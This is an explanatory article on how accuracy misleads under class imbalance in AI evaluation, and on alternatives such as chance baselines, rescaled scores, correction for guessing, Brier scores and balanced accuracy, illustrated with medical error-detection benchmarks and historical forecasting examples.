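# Chance baselines, class imbalance and balanced accuracy in evaluating AI on binary and multiple-choice expert tasks

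## How a language model is scored on a classification task

In a classification task, a system must pick one answer for each item from a fixed list. Each possible answer is called a class. Spam filters and medical screening tests classify items in this way. Researchers also give classification tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test whether they can do part of an expert's job. Much of that job is hard to mark, so the researchers reduce it to a choice, such as whether to accept or reject a paper, whether a patient's record contains an error, or which of four options in a science exam is correct. They run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known correct answers, and publish the share it gets right.

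That share is the accuracy. An accuracy of 87% can be excellent, or worse than always giving the same answer, though readers tend to read it like a school mark. Telling these cases apart takes a few terms, most of them from medical testing.

### Two items and their answer keys

In a typical multiple-choice item from a medical exam, a large newborn has a swollen, tender left collarbone after a long labour and moves the left arm less than normal. An X-ray confirms the diagnosis. What should the doctors do next? The six options include surgery, a splint, an MRI scan and the correct answer, pinning the baby's sleeve to the shirt.

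*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, includes yes-or-no items built from medical exam questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote the right answer into a question's story to make a correct note, and a wrong answer into the same story to make a faulty one. The model reads a single note and decides whether it contains an error. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) prints one of the shortest faulty notes in full. In its three sentences, an investigator is studying enzyme activity in various people, one of them has a raised level of a particular enzyme, and the patient has homocystinuria. The diagnosis should be gout, so the correct label is "error".

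The annotators know the label because they inserted the error. For another part of MEDEC, medical students inserted errors into 244 of 488 real notes from hospitals in Washington State, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. The other 244 notes are labelled "no error" because nobody altered them. Those labels are less reliable, since real notes can already contain mistakes. In a US survey that Ben Abacha and colleagues cite, one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding a mistake.

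McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, mention other sources of answer keys, such as diagnostic codes already in patients' charts and the consensus of expert panels, and warn that these standards vary widely in rigour. For a peer-review task, the key is usually the conference's decisions. Accuracy measures agreement with the key, so errors in the key make it a less reliable measure of correctness.

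### From the model's text to a verdict

An evaluator has to convert a language model's text output into a class before scoring it. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) required a four-line reply (evidence, analysis, confidence, and "Error: Yes" or "Error: No") and took the verdict from the "Error" line. When that line was missing or malformed for either note in a matched pair, they dropped the pair from their paired score. They then checked that score against a version that filled in the missing verdicts at random.

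The rule used to extract an answer from a model's reply can change the score more than switching models would. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had one model answer 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the replies with three different rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% on identical text. Another of Verma's experiments varied only the maximum length of a reply. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments), because almost every reply was cut off before the answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Neither experiment used multiple-choice items, but a rule that looks for a letter can fail in the same way as one that looks for a number. Some evaluators instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters, but this method is sensitive to the layout of the prompt.

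### The two-by-two table

Once every reply has a readable verdict, the replies can be scored by counting. In a binary task, the class the system is meant to find is conventionally called "positive". In MEDEC, a positive note is one that contains an error. Combining the correct label with the system's answer gives four possible outcomes.

| | Note contains an error | Note is clean |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "error" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
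| System answers "no error" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Write N for the total number of notes. Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- prevalence = (TP + FN) / N, the share of notes that really contain an error;
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of faulty notes that the system flags, also known as recall or the true positive rate;
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of clean notes that the system clears;
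- accuracy = (TP + TN) / N, the share of all notes that it labels correctly.

These four are not independent. Split accuracy into its two parts, TP/N and TN/N, and multiply and divide each part by the size of its own column:

TP/N = (TP + FN)/N × TP/(TP + FN) = prevalence × sensitivity

TN/N = (TN + FP)/N × TN/(TN + FP) = (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Adding them gives the identity on which most of this subject rests:

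accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity (the share of errors the system finds) and specificity (the share of correct items it recognizes as correct). The weights are the shares of incorrect and correct items that the test's makers chose to include, so they don't depend on the system. At a prevalence of 50%, sensitivity and specificity count equally. When errors are rare, accuracy is close to specificity, and finding errors hardly affects the score.

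A six-option exam question has no natural positive class, so sensitivity and specificity do not apply directly. The evaluator counts right answers, and can also calculate how often the model is right when the correct answer is A, when it is B, and so on.

### A skilled system that scores below a constant answer

If 100 of 1,000 clinical notes contain an error, a system with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 60 of those 100 and clears 810 of the 900 clean notes.

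| | Error (100 notes) | Clean (900 notes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers "error" | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| System answers "no error" | 40 | 810 | 850 |

Accuracy is (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 87%. The identity gives the same result, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87. A system that marked every note "no error" without reading any of them would be right on all 900 clean notes and score 90%.

The system answers "error" on 150 notes. It is right on 60 of them, which a constant answer of "no error" would get wrong, and wrong on 90, which the constant answer would get right. The system therefore gets 30 fewer notes right, which accounts for the three-point loss in accuracy. A system beats the constant answer on accuracy only if more of its "error" answers are right than wrong. With this sensitivity and specificity, more than one in seven notes must contain an error for that to happen.

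The system clearly has some skill, though, since it flags 60% of faulty notes and only 10% of clean ones. A hospital that reread the 150 flagged notes would find 60 errors, compared with about 15 in 150 notes drawn at random and none with the stamp. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it gives a missed error the same weight as a false alarm, which few hospitals would do.

The numbers here are made up, but the same problem arose in 1884. That spring, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table of 2,803 forecasts. There were 51 tornadoes. Finley predicted 28 of them and forecast 72 others that did not occur, for an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would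 have scored 98.2%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page by Australian weather researchers, presents the case as a textbook classic.

The exercise stress test for heart disease is a medical case even closer to the running example. It has a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, rework published data on the test to compute its accuracy for groups of patients with different prevalence of the disease. The last column below adds the accuracy of a constant answer in each group.

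| Prevalence of disease | Accuracy of the stress test | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.4% | 95% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 63.1% | 90% |

All three rows show the same test. It is most accurate in a group where it does worse than always giving the same answer, and compared with that constant answer, it is most useful where its accuracy is only 75.5%. Ranking the three rows by accuracy would therefore give the wrong order of usefulness.

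### What to compare a score with, and which score to report

Two questions follow. With what should a reader compare a score? And which score should an evaluator report to begin with?

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using baselines to judge whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide mentions human performance as one example of a baseline. Random guessing and always giving the same answer are easier baselines to obtain, because they require only the answer key.

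Errors appear in 51.3% of MEDEC's test notes, so answering "error" every time scores 51.3%. In the tests by Ben Abacha and colleagues, an early ChatGPT scored 48.1%, below that baseline, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.2%. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%, though they marked only 569 of the 925 notes. By 2026 Myles and colleagues had raised GPT-5's score from 66.9% to 78.5% by using software to rewrite its instructions. A score of 78.5% is better than it sounds, because it is 27 points above always answering "error" and about level with the better doctor.

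Finley's critics did not agree on a replacement for his score. His own measure gave his 2,803 forecasts 0.966. According to Murphy, Gilbert's measure gave the same forecasts 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed one that gave 0.523, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle one that gave 0.142. A perfect forecaster would get 1 on all four measures.

The disagreement extends to language models. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that accuracy and two popular alternatives, precision and F1, are all sensitive to class imbalance. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

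### No skill, little skill and bias

A low score, or a score below the constant, can have quite different causes, and it is worth keeping them apart.

A no-skill system gives answers that do not depend on the content of the item. Examples are a stamp that puts the same label on every note and a program that flags 15% of notes at random. The program will flag about 15% of the faulty notes and about 15% of the clean ones. Equal flag rates on faulty and clean notes indicate no skill, whatever the accuracy.

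A weak system responds only slightly to the content. It might flag 20% of faulty notes and 15% of clean ones. On a small benchmark, it would be hard to distinguish from a system that flags notes at random, but a larger test would reveal the difference.

A system has a response bias if it leans towards one answer whatever the item. Bias is separate from skill, because a biased system can still tell good notes from bad. Zhang and Beheshti take this distinction from signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer separates signal from noise independently of how readily the observer answers "yes". They use "yes-bias" for a model that defaults to "error" and "no-bias" for one that defaults to "no error". To probe this bias, they ran every model with an additional prompt that told it to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. Such an instruction may change a model's bias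 without making it better at spotting errors.

Ben Abacha and colleagues report similar accuracies on MEDEC for two older models, 67.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 70.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also report how many errors of each type the models caught. These figures are enough to calculate the full two-by-two table for each model.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 51.3% prevalence | Accuracy at 10% prevalence |
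|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 38% | 67.5% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 78% | 70.2% | 77% |

Both models have some skill, since they flag far more of the faulty notes than of the clean ones. But o1-preview is strongly biased towards yes and flags 62% of clean notes, while Claude is slightly biased towards no. Half of the benchmark's notes contain errors, so these biases have little effect on accuracy. The last column uses the identity to calculate accuracy from the same two rates at the running example's prevalence. This assumes that the rates would hold on such notes, which nobody has checked. The gap between the models grows from under three points to 33, and both fall below the stamp's 90%.

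## What a system with no skill scores

Many systems ignore the contents of the notes, such as the stamp that marks every note "no error", a coin toss, or a program that flags every tenth note. On the running example of 1,000 notes, 100 of them faulty, such systems can score anywhere from 10%, by always answering "error", to 90%, by always answering "no error". "Better than chance" therefore means little unless the evaluator says which of these systems was outperformed.

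### Three baselines for accuracy

One formula gives the accuracy of all these systems. Suppose a task has k classes, class i makes up a share pᵢ of the items, and the system gives answer i on a share qᵢ of the items. The answers don't depend on the content, so the system is no more likely to answer i on an item of class i than on any other item. On average, then, a share pᵢ × qᵢ of the items belongs to class i and also gets the answer i. Adding up the classes gives

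expected accuracy = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Uniform guessing picks every answer equally often, so each q is 1/k. The class shares add up to 1, so the expected accuracy, called the chance level, is 1/k however unequal the shares are.

Proportional guessing gives each answer as often as it is correct, so each q equals its p, and the expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares. Someone who knows that one note in ten is faulty and flags one in ten at random is guessing proportionally.

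A system that always gives the same answer puts all the weight on one class, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the items. The best constant answer is the most common class, and no other blind strategy beats it on average. The q's add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted average of the class shares, which can't exceed the largest share.

| No-skill system | Expected accuracy | With a 90/10 split | A score of 70% is |
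|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 1/k | 50% | 20 points above |
| Proportional guessing | sum of the squared shares | 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% | 12 points below |
| Always the commonest class | largest share | 90% | 20 points below |

A score of 70% on this split does not show that a system has skill, even though a coin toss would average only 50%. A program that flags a quarter of the notes at random also averages 70%, because it flags about 25 of the 100 faulty notes and clears about 675 of the 900 clean ones. A system that catches all 100 faulty notes and wrongly flags 300 clean ones gets the same 700 right, but it has considerable skill.

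A score is evidence of skill by itself only if it exceeds the share of the most common class and the test is long enough to rule out luck. Below that share, accuracy can't distinguish a reader who flags cases at random from a skilled one who flags too many. This problem goes away when the classes are equally common. For example, if the correct answers to a four-option exam are spread evenly over A to D, all three baselines are 25%.

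### Five similar classes and two unequal ones

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) tested 19 systems on picking the right specialty out of five from symptoms that patients in Bangladesh had described in everyday Bangla. The choice of baseline hardly matters in this task because the 546 test descriptions were spread fairly evenly across the specialties: 129 for general medicine, 118 for gynaecology, 117 for dermatology, 101 for paediatrics and 81 for gastroenterology.

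Uniform guessing should score 20% here. Guessing in proportion to the five class shares gives 20.5%, the sum of the squared shares, and always answering "medicine" scores 129/546, or 23.6%. Ali and colleagues got the same figures, the first two by simulation. The systems scored from 65.9%, for a simple decision tree, to 90.3%, for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, so far above all three baselines that the choice among them matters little.

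The full collection covered 20 specialties, but Ali and colleagues dropped the 15 rarest because they had too few records. Medicine accounted for 645 of the original 3,798 records, so on all 20 classes a system that always answered "medicine" would score 17%, more than three times the chance level of 5%.

With two unequal classes the baseline can overtake the systems. An October 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte, Festor and colleagues, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 computer models that classify a written or transcribed statement as truthful or deceptive. The models came from 161 reports and 97 datasets, some with equal numbers of lies and truths and some heavily lopsided. Loconte and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from m, the share of the commonest class:

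ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = 1.07 + 1.40 × (m − 0.5)

They report the predictions for splits of 50%, 60% and 90%. The rows below for 70% and 80% come from applying the formula to those splits.

| Share of the commonest class | Predicted accuracy | Constant answer | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 50% | 24.4 |
| 60% | 77.0% | 60% | 17.0 |
| 70% | 79.4% | 70% | 9.4 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 80% | 1.6 |
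| 90% | 83.6% | 90% | −6.4 |

Accuracy rises down the table while the lead over always guessing the most common class shrinks. That lead reaches zero when the class makes up about 82% of the statements. Someone who compared a study reporting 84% accuracy with one reporting 74%, without knowing their class shares, would wrongly think the first was more impressive.

Loconte and colleagues conclude that the models make too little use of the imbalance, which seems right as far as accuracy goes. A detector that correctly identifies 74.4% of both lies and truths would score 74.4% at every split, so the rise to 83.6% means that the models favour the more common class somewhat. A detector designed to maximise accuracy would favour it more, and would never do worse than the constant answer, because it could always fall back on it. But a model that scores below the constant answer may still be good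 at spotting lies, as the system with 87% accuracy was at spotting errors. The regression also averages over very different studies. Real differences between datasets and reports, rather than sampling error, account for 99.6% of the variation in reported accuracy, so the curve is a poor guide to any single model.

### Mixed numbers of options and several right answers

When the number of options k varies between questions, the chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions, not 1 divided by the average k. On an exam with 50 true-or-false questions and 50 ten-option questions, a guesser expects 25 right answers from the first half and 5 from the second, or 30% overall. Dividing 1 by the average of six options would put the chance level at 16.7% and count about 13 percentage points of guessing as skill.

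When a question has several correct options, the baseline depends on the marking rule. Suppose two of five options are correct:

- If naming either one earns the mark, a guesser succeeds 2 times in 5, or 40%.
- If the question asks for two options and both must be right, there are ten possible pairs, so the chance level is 10%.
- If the question doesn't state how many are correct and the whole set must match, tossing a coin for each option succeeds once in 32 attempts, about 3%.
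- If the marker gives credit option by option, coin tosses score 50%, and leaving every box empty scores 60%, because three of the five boxes should be empty.

The last rule turns a multiple-choice question into five yes-or-no items with unequal classes, so the constant answer beats chance again. Readers can't work out what a guesser would score unless the benchmark's description includes the marking rule.

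### The rescaled score and the correction for guessing

Once the baseline b is known, an evaluator can build it into the score s:

rescaled score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling sets the baseline to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. A score of 60% rescales to 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 with two options, 0.35/0.75 = 0.47 with four, and 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 with ten. The formula also works when the baseline is the score from always giving the same answer. Always answering "error" scores 51.3% on the MEDEC clinical notes, a yes-or-no task, so GPT-5's 78.5% rescales to 0.56, the same as 60% on a ten-option exam.

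Examiners invented the same calculation long before language models. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching text for people who set exams, explains where it came from. When multiple-choice tests spread, critics objected that students could score by guessing, and that the results came out higher than on short-answer tests. So examiners assumed that a student either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. With four options, one blind guess in four succeeds, which makes one lucky point for every three wrong answers. The examiner can't see the lucky points but can count the wrong answers, and takes off a third of a point for each:

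corrected score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

In Frary's example, a student taking a 50-question test with five options per question answers 25 correctly, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The corrected score is 25 − 12/4 = 22, because the examiner assumes that the student guessed on 15 questions and got three right by luck.

To see that this is the rescaled score, take a test with N questions and no blanks. There are sN right answers and (1 − s)N wrong ones, so the corrected score per question is

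s − (1 − s)/(k − 1) = (sk − 1)/(k − 1) = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

which is the rescaled score with b = 1/k. As a check, 60 right and 40 wrong on 100 four-option questions gives 60 − 40/3 = 46.7, the same 0.47 as before.

The two formulas give different results when some answers are missing. Suppose a model guesses on 80 of 100 four-option questions and its other 20 replies are cut off before the answer. It gets about 20 right and 60 wrong. The examiners' rule ignores the blanks and gives 20 − 60/3 = 0, the appropriate score for guessing. A typical benchmark counts an unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy is 20% and the rescaled score is −0.07. A slightly negative score may therefore result only from formatting problems.

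If the know-or-guess assumption held, the rescaled score would be the share of questions to which the system knows the answer, but it rarely holds. Lord (1974) called it "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, but went on to defend the formula on a different assumption. The main problem is partial knowledge. Frary considers a student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gets 5 right and 10 wrong on average, so the corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, rather than 0.

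In general, a test-taker who rules out r of k options and guesses among the rest gets a rescaled score of

r / ((k − r)(k − 1))

Frary's student gets 1/9, or 0.11. Ruling out two of four options gives 0.33. On a ten-option test, a system that always narrows the field to two options and guesses between them gets 0.44 without being able to identify any answer outright. Its ability to rule out options justifies a score above zero, but 0.44 should not be read as knowledge of 44% of the material. For this reason, Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer and warns against treating the result as what the student would have scored on a fill-in-the-blank test.

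People also underrate what they know. Frary cites a 1977 study by Rowley and Traub whose data suggest that students who think they know nothing about a question still do better than chance on it. A language model's partial knowledge may not even concern the subject, since a system that reads only the options can sometimes beat 1/k. Wrong beliefs, by contrast, lower scores. A student who is sure that the right option is wrong will rule it out and guess among the others, and over many such questions will score below zero.

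Rescaling accuracy to account for chance doesn't change the order of systems on a single test if every system answers every question. In that case, the rescaled score increases linearly with accuracy.

### Averages over several tests

Rescaling can change the order of systems when an evaluator averages tests with different baselines. It multiplies every raw point by 1/(1 − b), where b is the chance baseline. A point gained becomes 2 points on a two-option test, 1.33 on a four-option test and 1.11 on a ten-option test. It stays 1 on a test where the system writes its own answer, because a random string is almost never right. An average of rescaled scores therefore gives the most extra weight to the tests with the fewest options.

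Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, corrected for guessing on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of such models. Its *Scores Normalization* describes the method, which subtracts the random-guessing baseline from each benchmark's score, rescales the result to run from 0 to 100, and then averages the benchmarks. A raw score of 60% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions written by experts, became 46.67.

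The leaderboard also includes MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles in three parts, with two, five and three options. The documentation gives the example of a model that scores 70%, 40% and 60% on them. These scores rescale to 40, 25 and 40, which average 35. Averaging the raw scores first, with equal weights, and then rescaling against the average baseline of 34.4% gives 33.9. The difference is small in this example, but it shows that two evaluators who both say "rescaled for chance" can publish different numbers for the same results.

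Hugging Face explained the change in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, its announcement of the leaderboard's second version. On raw averages, the two hardest of the six benchmarks seemed to be a set of competition mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test. After rescaling, GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro as one of the two hardest. Most models of the time were close to random on GPQA, but the raw scores had hidden this because they included the 25 points expected from guessing. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a rescaled GPQA score of 4.92, equivalent to a raw score of about 28.7%, less than 4 points above chance.

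The announcement also gives an invented example in which rescaling reverses a ranking. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test. Model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. Under the leaderboard's rule, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0. The averages are then 2 and 5, so B leads.

The reversal happens only because the leaderboard set all negative results to 0. B's 40 is below chance, and the plain formula turns it into −20. Without the floor, B would average −5 and A would still be ahead. Hugging Face's reason for the floor is that 40 is just an unlucky guess. That is plausible on a short test but much less so on a long one, where a score that far below chance usually means something systematic is wrong. A model that guesses scores above chance about as often as below it, so raising its negative results to 0 also pushes its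 average over many tests above zero. An evaluator who wants no skill to mean zero should keep the negative scores.

Another way to present the same information is to divide a system's error rate by the baseline's, as the blogger stephantul recommends in *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*. The result is 1 minus the rescaled score. In one of the post's examples, a classifier has 98% accuracy on a task where the baseline has 92%, and 80% on another where the baseline has 20%. The raw scores are 18 points apart, but on both tasks the classifier's error rate is a quarter of the baseline's (2% against 8%, and 20% against 80%).

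In that example, the baseline is 92%, so each raw percentage point becomes 12.5 rescaled points, and a few lucky answers can change the rescaled score a lot. When the baseline is very high, I would want the raw counts printed next to the rescaled score.

### Probability forecasts

Some tasks require a probability instead of a verdict. The usual score for these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

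A forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, whatever the mix of outcomes. If a share π of the events happen, a constant forecast of q scores

π(1 − q)² + (1 − π)q²

which is smallest when q equals π, and then comes to π(1 − π). For balanced outcomes this is 0.25 again. If only one event in ten happens, always saying 10% scores 0.09, so a Brier score of 0.15 on such a set would be worse than a constant, although it is well below 0.25. Drawing a probability at random each time is worse than either, with an expected score of 0.33.

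Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested models against this baseline on 6,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers a certain gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. Each model read the results of up to 16 related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a constant 50% scored 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did not do significantly better.

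Yet both models could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one the higher probability about 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 75%, compared with 50% for a system with no skill. Their probabilities were too low across the board. In an extreme case, a forecaster that gives every true hypothesis 25% and every false one 5% separates them perfectly, but its Brier score on a balanced set is (0.5625 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.28, worse than the constant forecast's.

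Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model directly on this kind of score, and its best version reached 0.177. A perfect score is 0, so this rescales to (0.25 − 0.177)/0.25 = 0.29. Just telling the models to start from a probability of 50% slightly improved the match between forecasts and outcomes but worsened the ranking of hypotheses.

### The best blind strategy for any metric

Always choosing the most common class is the best blind strategy for accuracy, but not for every metric. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) works out the best blind strategy for each of the common metrics in binary classification. It covers every program that labels a random share θ of the items positive and the rest negative, so θ = 0 means always answering "no" and θ = 1 means always answering "yes". The Dutch Draw baseline for a metric is the highest expected score over all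 values of θ, and calculating it requires no training or simulation.

The program labels a share θ of the positive items and a share 1 − θ of the negative items correctly, so its expected accuracy at prevalence π is πθ + (1 − π)(1 − θ). This is linear in θ, so its maximum is at θ = 0 or θ = 1 and equals the larger class share. The program's expected balanced accuracy is (θ + 1 − θ)/2 = 0.5 for every θ.

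The table applies the method to the running example, in which 10% of the notes contain errors. The last column gives the scores of the system with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Precision is the share of flagged notes that really contain an error, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

| Metric | Best blind strategy | Dutch Draw baseline | The system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
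| Accuracy | always "no error" | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | always "error" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Precision | flag any share at random | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| F1 | always "error" | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | any | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same system scores below the baseline on two metrics and well above it on three. No system can beat the baseline for sensitivity, because labeling every item "error" already gives a perfect score. Sensitivity reported alone therefore cannot demonstrate skill.

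van de Bijl and colleagues leave open whether some other blind method could outdo theirs. If the items come in random order, none can. Any method that ignores the content ends up labelling some number of items as positive, and since the order is random, it does no better on average than a program that picks that number of items by lot. Those programs are exactly the ones the Dutch Draw already searches.

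In one test, van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard methods to detect heart disease from patients' records and scored them on F1. About 58% of the test patients had the disease, so answering "disease" every time scores 0.735. A decision tree scored 0.727, and a method that copies the labels of similar patients scored 0.710. They call scoring below this baseline a major warning sign and say that the decision tree should not be used. But both methods had learned something about heart disease, because their accuracy on the same patients was 71%, against a baseline of 58%, and their balanced accuracies were 0.72 and 0.73, against 0.5. F1 doesn't count healthy patients who are correctly identified, so when most patients are ill, a program that labels everyone ill gets a high score. The other three methods, including logistic regression at 0.914, beat the baseline on every metric.

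Their second test uses ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50 test images in each. They treated each category as a yes-or-no question, such as "sock or not?". Always answering "no" is right on 49,950 of the 50,000 images, an accuracy of 99.9%. Six well-known image-recognition models each scored below 99.9% on 43 to 112 categories, and in 24 categories none of the six scored above it.

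## Balanced accuracy, step by step

A program that answers "not a sock" to every ImageNet photograph has an accuracy of 99.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as expected from guessing by coin flip. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, here 0% on the 50 socks and 100% on the 49,950 other pictures, so both classes count equally despite their different sizes.

With two classes, the formula is

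balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

In the running example, the system's sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.90 average to a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The stamp that marks every note "no error" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which average to 0.50. The stamp has higher accuracy than the system, 90% versus 87%, but its balanced accuracy is 25 percentage points lower.

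With k classes, the evaluator works out the recall of each class, meaning the share of its items that the system labels correctly, and takes the plain average:

balanced accuracy = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example with three classes of 50, 30 and 20 items. The system gets 80 of the 100 items right, but only half of the smallest class. The counts that fit the published figures are 45 of 50, 25 of 30 and 10 of 20, which give recalls of 90%, 83.3% and 50%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these recalls, 74.4%, compared with an accuracy of 80%.

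Many papers call balanced accuracy "macro recall", which is different from "micro recall" and "weighted recall". Micro recall pools all the items and equals accuracy when each item has one correct label. Weighted recall averages the recalls of the classes, weighting each by the class's share of the items, which also gives accuracy.

### Why every no-skill system scores 1/k

As before, let qᵢ be the share of items to which a no-skill system gives answer i. On average it gives that answer to the same share of every class, including class i itself. Its expected recall on class i is therefore qᵢ, and

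expected balanced accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k = 1/k

because the shares of its answers add up to 1. Unlike in the formula for accuracy, the class shares never come in, and the system's habits cancel out.

| No-skill system, 100 faulty and 900 clean notes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Flags one note in ten at random | 10% | 90% | 82% | 50% |
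| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

With two classes, 50% is the right baseline for balanced accuracy on any test, but it is the right baseline for accuracy only when the classes are equally common.

The proof gives the expected score. A constant answer gets exactly 1/k, but a random guesser's score varies around that value by an amount that depends on the size of the test. The proof also assumes that every item gets an answer from the list. If a tenth of a model's replies are unreadable and the evaluator counts them as wrong, the q's add up to 0.9 and the floor drops to 0.9/k. The floor also drops if a model can choose a class that has no items in the test.

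With two classes, the converse is also true. A balanced accuracy of exactly 50% means that sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, so the system flags faulty and clean notes at the same rate and has no skill. With three or more classes, a system can score at chance and still have skill. Suppose a program sorts patients into "home", "clinic" and "emergency", gets every home case right, and swaps the other two labels. Its recalls are 100%, 0% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is one third, the chance level, even though it separates the three groups perfectly. Only the full table of answers against correct labels would reveal the swap.

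### When it equals accuracy

Accuracy is also an average of the class recalls, but it weights each one by the size of its class. If the classes are all the same size, every weight is 1/k and the two scores are the same number. They also agree if the system does equally well on every class, whatever the sizes. For two classes with prevalence π, subtracting one formula from the other gives

accuracy − balanced accuracy = (π − ½) × (sensitivity − specificity)

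In the running example this is (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.12, the gap between the accuracy of 0.87 and the balanced accuracy of 0.75. The two differ only when the classes are imbalanced and the system does better on one class than the other. Accuracy is higher when the system does better on the more common class, as it usually does. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview, gives a typical example, with an accuracy of 0.689 and a balanced accuracy of 0.615.

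The definition of balanced accuracy doesn't include prevalence, so changing the mix of items doesn't change the score as long as the recall for each class stays the same. The accuracy of the exercise stress test for heart disease fell from 89.4% to 63.1% as the disease became more common, but its balanced accuracy was 75.5% in every group of patients.

### Youden's J

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Since the sum of the two rates is twice the balanced accuracy,

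J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

J is balanced accuracy rescaled as in the previous section, with a baseline of one half. It equals the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so the system in the running example has a J of 60% − 10% = 0.50. Every no-skill system has an expected J of 0. J and balanced accuracy always rank systems in the same order.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) pictures this as a bet. The system stakes one coin on each answer, and a bookmaker pays out on correct answers at fair odds, the total number of items divided by the number in the item's class. A correct answer pays 1,000/100 = 10 coins on a faulty note and 1,000/900, or about 1.11, on a clean one. The system collects 600 coins on the faulty notes and 900 on the clean ones, or 1,500 for the 1,000 it staked. Its profit per bet is half a coin, which equals J. The stamp collects 1,000 coins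 from its 900 correct answers and breaks even. Van de Bijl and colleagues list "Bookmaker Informedness" among J's other names.

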